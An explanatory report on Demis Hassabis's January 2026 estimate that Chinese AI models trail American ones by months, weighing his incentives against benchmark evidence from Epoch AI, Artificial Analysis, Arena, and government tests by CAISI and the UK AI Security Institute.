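# Demis Hassabis's January 2026 estimate that Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones

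## What Hassabis said, and how far an insider's estimate can be trusted

On 16 January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that Chinese AI models might be only "a matter of months" behind American and other Western ones. He was speaking on *The Tech Download*, a podcast that the American broadcaster CNBC launched that day. Google DeepMind builds Google's Gemini models. Hassabis co-founded its predecessor, DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The gap matters to governments as well as companies because the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to slow Chinese developers down.

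The fullest account of the interview comes from Gülen (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*. Hassabis said that Chinese models were closer to Western ones than people had expected a year or two earlier. Opinion had begun to shift in January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, which did well even though the company reported using weaker chips and far less money than its American rivals. In TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis cites the technology group Alibaba and the start-ups Moonshot AI and Zhipu as evidence of progress. Gülen mentions all three companies, but as background, so the names may have come from the reporters rather than from Hassabis.

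Hassabis said Chinese labs had shown that they could catch up, but he questioned whether they could "actually innovate something new, like a new transformer". The transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is the basis of today's large language models. Hassabis said he had seen no Chinese equivalent. He granted that China has world-class engineers and attributed the shortfall more to "mindset" than to technology (Stellar Moments, a site that summarises interviews, has "mentality issue" instead). He estimated that inventing something is about 100 times harder than copying it.

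Some of the coverage turned his estimate into a forecast. Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models* described China as "potentially reaching the frontier within just a few months", and TechCentral.ie wrote of months before the gap closes. The words that Gülen and Neowin both quote are about how far behind Chinese models were, and a gap can stay the same size over time. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave odds that same month on the separate question of whether a Chinese company will overtake the Americans.

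### Davos, and the rest of 2026

The following week, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis told Emily Chang of Bloomberg that Chinese companies were "maybe only six months behind, not one or two years behind the frontier". He singled out ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the most capable of them. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) summarises the interview. Here "one or two years" was the size of the lag he was rejecting, whereas on CNBC he had used the phrase for how long ago people had held the older view.

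He also called the alarm over DeepSeek "a massive overreaction in the West". He argued that DeepSeek had exaggerated how little computing power it needed, because it had relied on Western models and trained on their outputs. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. Hassabis had made the same charge eleven months earlier. DeepSeek had reported spending $5.6 million on computing to train its model, and Fortune (2025) reported that, in his view, the company seemed to have distilled from Western models, but noted that he gave no specifics.

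Hassabis's main public statement of the summer, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, proposed an American standards body to test the most capable models before release, whatever their country of origin. The essay describes an intense commercial and geopolitical race but doesn't estimate who is ahead or by how much. In an accompanying interview, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he warned that within 18 months open-source models that no government controls could contain the hacking abilities then causing alarm, along with graver biological and nuclear threats. This warning is not a revised estimate of the Chinese lag, because open-source models come from many countries and he expected some of the dangers to come from future models.

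Three weeks later, on 5 August, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, announced a reorganisation in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and the development of Gemini. Both January estimates therefore date from when Hassabis still ran the lab.

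### What "months behind" measures

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Some are closed, meaning that customers can use them only through the owner's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and run the model on their own machines. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method.

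Benchmark scores allow two quite different answers to the question of how far behind China is. The score gap is the difference between two models on the same date. The time lag is how long ago the leading American model first reached the level that the best Chinese model has now. Suppose that in January the best American model scores 80 on some benchmark and the best Chinese model 70, and that the first American model to score 70 appeared the previous July. The score gap is ten points and the time lag is six months. Roughly,

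score gap ≈ time lag × the leader's rate of improvement.

If the Americans then double their pace and the Chinese labs stay exactly six months behind, the score gap grows to twenty points but the time lag doesn't change. On an easy benchmark, the score gap nearly vanishes once every good model scores close to 100, whatever the lag in harder work. Hassabis was talking about a time lag, so the size of the score gap alone doesn't prove him right or wrong.

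Hassabis did not say, among other things, which models he was comparing. If one Chinese company is well ahead of the others, comparing each country's best model will give a shorter lag than comparing typical models from each country's labs. At Davos he named ByteDance as the strongest Chinese company, so he may have been thinking mainly of its models. Anyone who checks the claim only against open-weight models will also miss any models that Chinese companies keep closed.

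Hassabis also did not say which tasks he meant. In the Bloomberg interview he described current AI as having "jagged intelligence", excellent at some things and poor at others. If so, there is no reason to expect the same lag on every task. A Chinese model could match American models in mathematics and be a year behind them at running a long software project. "Six months" might then be a fair average without being the actual lag on either task.

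The size of the lag also depends on whether it is counted from when labs finish their models or from when they release them, and in 2026 the delay between the two became long enough to matter. Nolan reported in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro was well behind its original June launch target. Axios reported that a US export-control order froze the most powerful models of Anthropic, the company behind Claude, which then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. It also reported that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners the government had vetted. If an American lab has a model for four months before releasing it, outsiders who count from release dates will underestimate the lag by four months, unless Chinese labs hold their models back for just as long.

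Finally, "months" could mean three or eleven. The Davos figure narrows this, though Hassabis qualified it with "maybe". The difference matters because a lead can disappear in well under a year, as Google's own record suggests. Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, according to Fortune (2026). By August 2026 the magazine judged that Google's models could not compete with the best American ones on intelligence and coding benchmarks, and that even some open-source Chinese models were outshining them. Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* on 29 November that Google was back among the leaders, according to the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo* (이, 2026).

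### Hassabis as a witness

In the reported interviews, Hassabis did not cite a benchmark or compare two specific models. His estimate therefore rests on his word, and how far it can be trusted depends on what he could know and what he stood to gain.

Hassabis knew a lot about the American side. The head of a frontier lab sees models that are still in training, the results of private tests, and the cost of each improvement. When a Chinese company publishes a model, his researchers can also test it against Google's past systems, including unreleased ones, and look up when Google first had something as good. No outsider can make this comparison, which measures the lag almost directly. But a lag counted from internal dates will be longer than one counted from public releases, and Hassabis did not say which he was using. January 2026 was a good time for him to judge, since Google then had one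 of the strongest models in the world. By August he would have had to judge the frontier partly from other companies' products.

Hassabis had much less of an advantage in judging Chinese models. Anyone can study open-weight models and published papers, and he presumably knew no more than other outsiders about what ByteDance or Alibaba had in training. His charge that DeepSeek had relied on the outputs of Western models might rest on private knowledge, since an AI company can look for suspicious patterns in how its own service is used, but he offered no evidence that others could check.

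Hassabis had a clear commercial interest, but it could have biased his estimate in either direction. Google sells access to Gemini, and a chief executive gains little with customers by telling them that rivals are half a year behind. To that extent, the estimate is more believable because it ran against his interest. He was also sceptical of Chinese claims and had spent the previous year playing down DeepSeek's. On the other hand, a close Chinese rival strengthens the industry's political arguments. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025) reported that technology executives at Davos in January 2025 were urging the United States and its allies to build more data centres and get the balance of regulation right in order to stay ahead of China. By July, however, Hassabis himself wanted governments to set up a testing regime and, if the dangers grew,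 coordinate a slowdown.

His doubt about Chinese invention deserves more suspicion, because DeepMind sells itself on its own inventiveness. In the CNBC interview he called the lab a "modern day Bell Labs", after the American research laboratory whose discoveries won several Nobel Prizes, and at Davos he credited Google and DeepMind with about 90% of the breakthroughs the AI industry relies on. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* treats the 90% figure as a positioning statement as much as a historical claim, which seems fair. He may still be right about China, but his word alone should count for less on who invents than on how many months behind Chinese models are.

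His own July proposal points to a better kind of evidence. He wanted the standards body to decide which models count as "Frontier-class" by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks, and eventually to write its own held-out tests, which are kept private so that developers cannot train their models on them. He wanted these tests to be independent of the labs, including his own.

### What other insiders estimated

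A year before Hassabis's estimate, Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Alphabet, told Bloomberg at Davos in January 2025 that "we're probably a year-plus ahead in models", but added that the outcome was not a foregone conclusion. Alphabet sells AI and was spending heavily on it, and Porat runs its investments, not its research.

About a week later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a more exact estimate. According to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis ‘Calm and Confident’ About AI Strategy*, he wrote that DeepSeek's model came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older. This is the easiest of these statements to check, because it compares a particular Chinese model with American models of a stated age. Amodei had his own reasons for speaking up. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, whose success had just lowered the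 share price of the American chipmaker Nvidia, and he used the same essay to argue for strict controls on chip exports to China.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, went further than any of them. In 2025 he said that China was well ahead of the United States on energy, well behind on chips, and "right there" on AI models, which implies a lag of about zero. Huang also had the most direct financial stake in being believed. American export rules keep Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, and the rules are harder for Washington to justify if Chinese labs have caught up without those chips. His remark is weak evidence of the size of the gap because he gave no figure and cited no test.

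How much the gap narrowed during 2025 depends on which of these earlier estimates one accepts. Hassabis's six months implies that the American lead at least halved from Porat's figure of more than a year, but shrank by only one to four months from Amodei's seven to ten, a change small enough to fall within the uncertainty implied by "maybe". Porat and Hassabis worked for the same company and had broadly the same interest in how the race looked, so the difference between their figures is harder to attribute to salesmanship. But Porat spoke in the week that DeepSeek released R1, and her estimate may already have been out of date.

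## What public benchmarks showed about DeepSeek, Qwen and their successors

The measurement closest in time to Hassabis's interviews comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It found that since 2023 the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

These figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. Two American models anchor the scale, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

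### The lag on the day of the interview

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the highest score a Chinese model had achieved by then. It then finds the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The time since that day is the lag, and Epoch AI averages the lags across all days.

On 16 January 2026, when CNBC released its podcast, the relevant scores were these:

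| Model | Company | Released | ECI | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.33 | 136.87–141.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 144.60 | 140.97–147.18 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 145.05 | 142.80–146.99 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 145.28 | 139.81–153.20 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 146.76 | 144.48–148.80 |
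| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 153.99 | 151.50–159.37 |

Qwen3-Max had the best Chinese score, 146.28. In early April 2025 the leading American model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 144.03. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, was the first American model to beat Qwen3-Max's score. As of 16 January 2026, the lag was therefore exactly nine months, compared with the six months Hassabis suggested at Davos the following week.

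The nine-month figure depends on small differences between uncertain scores. The error ranges of the three newer Chinese models overlap almost completely, so their order means little. All three ranges extend above o3's score, and Qwen3-Max's also extends above GPT-5's.

The scores also change, because new test results alter the estimates for old models. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI had DeepSeek-V3.2 at 146.47, o3 at 147.06 and Qwen3-Max down at 143.82. DeepSeek-V3.2 now counts as o3's equal, and the first clearly better American model is o3-pro, which OpenAI released on 10 June 2025. This shortens the lag on 16 January to just over seven months. But o3-pro is only 1.04 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2. If the difference were 0.05 smaller, the two would count as equal, the first better model would be GPT-5, and the lag would be just over five months. The same method applied to the same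 day can therefore give a lag of anywhere from five to nine months, which includes Hassabis's six.

### Why the lag keeps growing and then drops

A lag measured in time grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking had already scored 145.26 in July 2025. Over the next six months the best Chinese score rose by 0.02 points, and the lag grew from about 100 days to nine months.

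Those 100 days are less than the four-month minimum that Epoch AI reported, probably because Epoch counts from the release of the last American model that the Chinese one had matched. For Alibaba's July model, that was Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in late March, which gives the four months. By the same method, the lag on 16 January was nearly ten months.

The September 2026 scores show the same pattern over the rest of the year. Applying the rule to those scores gives the lags below, which start from the release of the first clearly better American model.

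| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese model (ECI) | First clearly better American model (ECI) | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.47) | o3-pro (147.51) | 7.2 |
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | GPT-5 (150.00) | 5.7 |
| 30 March | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | GPT-5 (150.00) | 7.7 |
| 31 March | Qwen 3.6 Plus (149.37) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.06) | 4.4 |
| 19 May | Qwen3.7-Max (153.55) | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.07) | 5.2 |
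| 15 July | Qwen3.7-Max (153.55) | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.07) | 7.1 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 (157.33) | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55) | 4.4 |
| 13 August | Kimi K3 (157.33) | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55) | 5.3 |

On 31 March a gain of little more than one point cut the lag by over three months. The measured lag is therefore much smaller just after a big Chinese release than the day before. Eleven days after Hassabis spoke on the CNBC podcast, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 and the lag fell below six months.

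Averaged over every day from 1 January to 13 August, the lag was six months. Measuring from the last American model that a Chinese model had matched would add three to eight weeks to the figures in the table and raise the average to a little over seven months. That average is about the same as the one since 2023, so these scores don't show the gap narrowing dramatically.

The average since 2023 includes an unusually long lag behind GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after OpenAI released it in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. Chinese labs did not pass GPT-4 until May 2024, which accounts for the 14-month maximum.

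### Why open-weight models seem closer

Epoch AI's estimates of how far open-weight models trail are shorter than its estimates for Chinese models. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models were 3.5 months behind the best models of any kind, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026, it put the average at four months. The difference is puzzling at first, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so both comparisons involve mostly the same models.

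Much of the difference comes from how each study treats a near tie. The US–China comparison allows a margin of one point. The open-weight studies count a model as having caught up unless its score is lower by a statistically significant amount, which is a far looser test when error ranges are several points wide. For the May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamplings of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these runs. Requiring a higher score outright raises the estimated lag from four months to six.

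The October 2025 study also averaged differently from the US–China comparison. For each level of capability that open-weight models had reached, it measured how long after the first closed model they got there. It excluded levels that no open-weight model had yet reached, so the average left out the time that open-weight developers had already spent trying to reach them. The US–China comparison includes that time in its measurement for each day.

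American companies release open-weight models too. Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best model. For a while, open-weight models therefore had no lag behind the best model, but Llama's release did not shorten the lag of Chinese models.

By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so the May study also gives a fair estimate of the Chinese lag. Six months seems the better of its two estimates, because the score gap averaged eight points over the period and Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year. At that pace, the frontier takes almost seven months to rise eight points. Epoch AI warned that its estimate may understate the gap, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading closed labs don't always release their best models.

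The lag also differs between tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's findings, lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test about assembling IKEA furniture (September 2026) and six to seven months in cybersecurity (October 2026).

### The lag in December 2026

The most recent calculation is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and writer. He used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. For each major open-weight model, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public.

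DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, about three months, only because 29 days had passed. That day Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

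Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot had already launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Counted from that date, the lag was only 52 days. Franzen also reported that the model had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis ranking, the Intelligence Index. A Chinese company could therefore be ahead of one leading American lab while still months behind another.

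Raschka's figures suggest that the lag at release shortened from about four months in January 2025 to about two in late 2026. They are not directly comparable with Epoch's seven-month average, which comes from a different index and includes the long waits between releases. Raschka left out closed Chinese models, so the true lag could be shorter. He noted that American labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make it longer.

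A developer's own choice of benchmarks can be even more flattering. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Those results may all be accurate, but on Epoch's index Kimi K3 is slightly behind Opus 4.8 (157.33 against 157.73) and almost four points behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

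### Gaps of a few per cent

News reports more often give the score gap, usually as a percentage, which can make it look as if Chinese models have almost caught up. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the American lead at 2.7% on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers to the same question. The best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model had 1,464.

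Arena ratings work like chess ratings, where the difference between two players predicts how often one beats the other. With a difference of 39 points, the expected share of votes for the American model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

If each vote picks a winner, voters choose the American model about 56% of the time, a preference small enough that someone who tried both models for an afternoon might not notice it.

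The 2.7% has no such meaning, because the ratings have no natural zero. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged but raise the lead to 8.4% (503 against 464). The 56% is more informative, although it describes people's preferences on the questions they happened to ask.

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, has tracked the gap between Chinese and American models on LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions change regularly. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a gap of 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. The analysts pointed to Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had reached the top of the ranking for agentic coding, where a model works through a programming task in many steps. They took Kimi K3 as a sign that Zhipu's success was not a one-off.

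On 9 October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. If that figure continues the Bloomberg Intelligence series, the gap halved in a few months. But it could come from a different benchmark, in which case the two numbers would not form a trend.

### How 6% can be half a year

In June 2026, the month of Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% figure, the best American model on Epoch's index was Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.48. The best Chinese model, Qwen3.7-Max, scored 153.55, which was 5.5% lower. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had passed that score on 11 December 2025, so by the end of June the Chinese lag was more than six and a half months.

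These findings are consistent because the leading score rises by only about 9% a year on this scale, so a shortfall of 5.5% represents more than half a year of progress. Epoch's scale has no natural zero either, so the percentage is useful only for this comparison. Scores had been rising faster on the index that Raschka used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 8% below the leader in December, a larger percentage gap than Qwen3.7-Max's in June, but it was only three months behind. Percentage gaps from different benchmarks therefore can't be ranked against each other.

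The leader's rate of improvement is also hard to track over several years, because benchmarks stop being useful. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, argues that each benchmark suits only a particular era. When Meta's Llama 2 was the open-weight challenger to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the relevant tests were multiple-choice questions, word problems and short pieces of code. To compare eras, SemiAnalysis set the best result of each era at 100 and averaged four benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama-2-70B scored 39.9.

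Followers can close most of a gap like that while the leaders move on to tasks the old tests don't cover, and a new gap appears once researchers adopt a harder test. This is a serious objection to reading Bloomberg Intelligence's falling percentages as steady progress toward parity. It applies less to Epoch's index, which estimates each test's difficulty and so gives more credit for success on harder ones. But the index can rank a model only after enough public results exist for it. In October 2025 Epoch AI could not yet score MiniMax-M2, a new Chinese open-weight model, and cautioned that the gap was probably smaller than it looked.

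## What government testers and private test sets found

A company's published benchmark scores for its own model can be accurate and still flattering, partly because the company picks the benchmarks, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3. When Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it published results from several cybersecurity tests. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. If Zhipu had published only the CyberGym result, GLM-5.3 would have looked level with the best American models.

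Another reason is contamination. Once a public benchmark's tasks and answers are online, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model can score well by remembering the answers. Developers can get a similar effect without a leak by training a model on tasks of the same type or adjusting it until its score rises. Held-out benchmarks prevent memorisation, but they can't stop developers from training models on similar tasks.

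*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. Like Epoch AI in October 2025, it measures how long after the first closed model an open-weight model reached each level of performance. Open-weight models were about four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. From July 2024 onwards, counting only Chinese open-weight models made almost no difference to the gap.

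Leaks and training to the test probably explain some of that difference, but the longer lag may also partly reflect the type of task, since all three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests were private. Testers who want to keep their tasks private also tend to run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where technical faults can lower the scores.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most detailed government test of a Chinese model comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body within the US standards agency NIST. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. CAISI (2026) found it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

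CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held out. One was PortBench, which CAISI wrote and in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. The other was ARC-AGI-2's "semi-private" set of abstract reasoning puzzles, which a few outside parties may have seen. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings, and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on the science test GPQA-Diamond. It also controlled the software tools and the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) each model could use, so that no model could do better just by working longer.

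These are the percentages of tasks that each model solved, with CAISI's overall score in the last row:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
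| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Overall score | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall score comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

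p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model's odds of success on a task, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, so a model succeeds half the time when the two are equal. If two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI scales ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds.

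GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4, so its odds of solving a given task are 3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, its odds are 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5, so GPT-5.5 succeeds 12.5/13.5 ≈ 93% of the time. On an easier task that DeepSeek V4 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 99% of the time, which is why the score gap shrinks on easy tests.

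CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results, weighting all domains equally and all benchmarks equally within each domain. DeepSeek V4's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

CAISI then looked at the results in DeepSeek's own technical report, on which DeepSeek V4 seemed about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. But DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the model's reasoning fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested that it trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, wrote in *DeepSeek V4* that the lag felt longer.

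DeepSeek also disclosed its losses. Its main table compares DeepSeek V4 with five other models on 22 benchmarks, and V4 comes first on only three. But the table makes V4 look stronger by leaving out cybersecurity tests and ARC-AGI-2.

### Where the eight months come from

On six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 was between zero and seven percentage points behind GPT-5.5. On the other three (ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the cybersecurity test), it was 33 to 39 points behind. Those three carry half the total weight in CAISI's weighting, because ARC-AGI-2 and the cybersecurity test are each the only benchmark in their domain. When the raw percentages are averaged with those weights, the gap is 20 points, and the three tests account for almost 18 of them. If all nine benchmarks counted equally, the average gap would be 14 points.

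The near tie in mathematics partly reflects easy tests, since GPT-5.5 scored at least 96% on all three. Easy tests can't fully explain the close science results, because GPT-5.5 solved only 79% of FrontierScience and still led by just five points. DeepSeek V4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests. Opus 4.6 was only about two months old, so an eight-month lag is hard to see in those results. CAISI's statistical model gives each AI model one ability score across all kinds of tasks, so the 93% in the example above is too high for some domains and too low for others.

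DeepSeek V4 was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, whose tasks are public, and 34 points behind on the private PortBench. The gap may be wider on PortBench because DeepSeek trained on leaked SWE-Bench tasks. But PortBench may also be better at separating strong models from weaker ones, since the score of GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, dropped just as far, from 73% to 41%. Either way, public coding scores can make a large difference in ability look small.

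Zhipu's claims for GLM-5.2 had the same problem. The company placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Even the older Opus 4.6 was well ahead of GLM-5.2.

CAISI had found this uneven pattern before Hassabis gave his estimate. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reported that the gaps were widest in software engineering and cybersecurity. In November CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, and it published the results five weeks before the CNBC podcast. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test (93.1% against 91.8%) and almost matched it on MMLU-Pro, a test of general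 knowledge (89.3% against 89.8%). On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, it scored 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5%.

CAISI did not give Kimi K2 Thinking's lag in months, but its results allow a rough check of Hassabis's estimate. The model solved 56.2% of tasks on SWE-Bench Verified, against 66.7% for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025. Unless a later Chinese model had done better, the lag on that test was at least seven months by mid-January. In mathematics there was hardly any lag. Hassabis's figure of six months is plausible as an average of such results, but would be too short for software engineering.

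### Objections to CAISI's figure

Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert (2026), who write about open-weight models in the newsletter *Interconnects*, criticised the DeepSeek result soon after it appeared. They objected in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that the large gap depends on three tests, each with a weakness. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only part of the cybersecurity benchmark and used its statistical model to estimate the full score. PortBench is private to CAISI, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Brand and Lambert also pointed out that the gap on Epoch AI's index had stayed at roughly three to seven months since the release of DeepSeek-R1.

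Brand and Lambert also argued that CAISI and Epoch AI both test models in overly simple conditions. In CAISI's coding tests, a model gets basic tools and a fixed token budget, whereas programmers use products such as Claude Code, which developers train their models to work with. This is a fair criticism of the absolute scores, but it is less clear what it means for the gap, since better tools could help American models as much as Chinese ones or more. Brand thinks the best open-weight models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

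CAISI answers the charge of selective testing by saying that it committed to its benchmarks in advance. That rules out picking tests because DeepSeek V4 did badly on them, but it doesn't show that CAISI weighted the benchmarks correctly, or that one set of abstract puzzles should count as much as all of software engineering.

The choice of tests may change the estimated gap by a couple of months. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 left out abstract reasoning. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of DeepSeek V4 on all seven software, science and mathematics benchmarks, yet CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2, which came out six months before GLM-5.2. Better cybersecurity results explain some of the improvement from eight months to six, but dropping ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning benchmark, may also have helped.

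Chinese developers could reasonably add that CAISI did not test the work their customers do. DeepSeek had people compare answers from its V4 model and Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese, without telling them which model had written which answer. They rated V4's answer at least as good 63% of the time. But DeepSeek designed the test itself, and 30 tasks is a small sample.

PortBench's secrecy is a harder problem. Outsiders can't check whether its tasks are fair, but publishing them would let developers train on them. The best available check is to compare its results with those of other people's private tests. The gap in *How far behind are open models* is eight to ten months, at least as long as CAISI's figure. This agreement is only partial support, because that analysis also includes ARC-AGI-2.

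CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, also belongs to a government with a stake in the result. The agency's mission includes representing American interests abroad and ensuring US dominance of international standards. That is a reason to seek confirmation elsewhere, but the agency's published findings don't all favour American companies. It found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs. It also judged GLM-5.2's cybersecurity skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a model only four months older, and British testers reached the same conclusion from their own tests.

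### The gap in cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tracked the cybersecurity skills of AI models since 2023. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. UK AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

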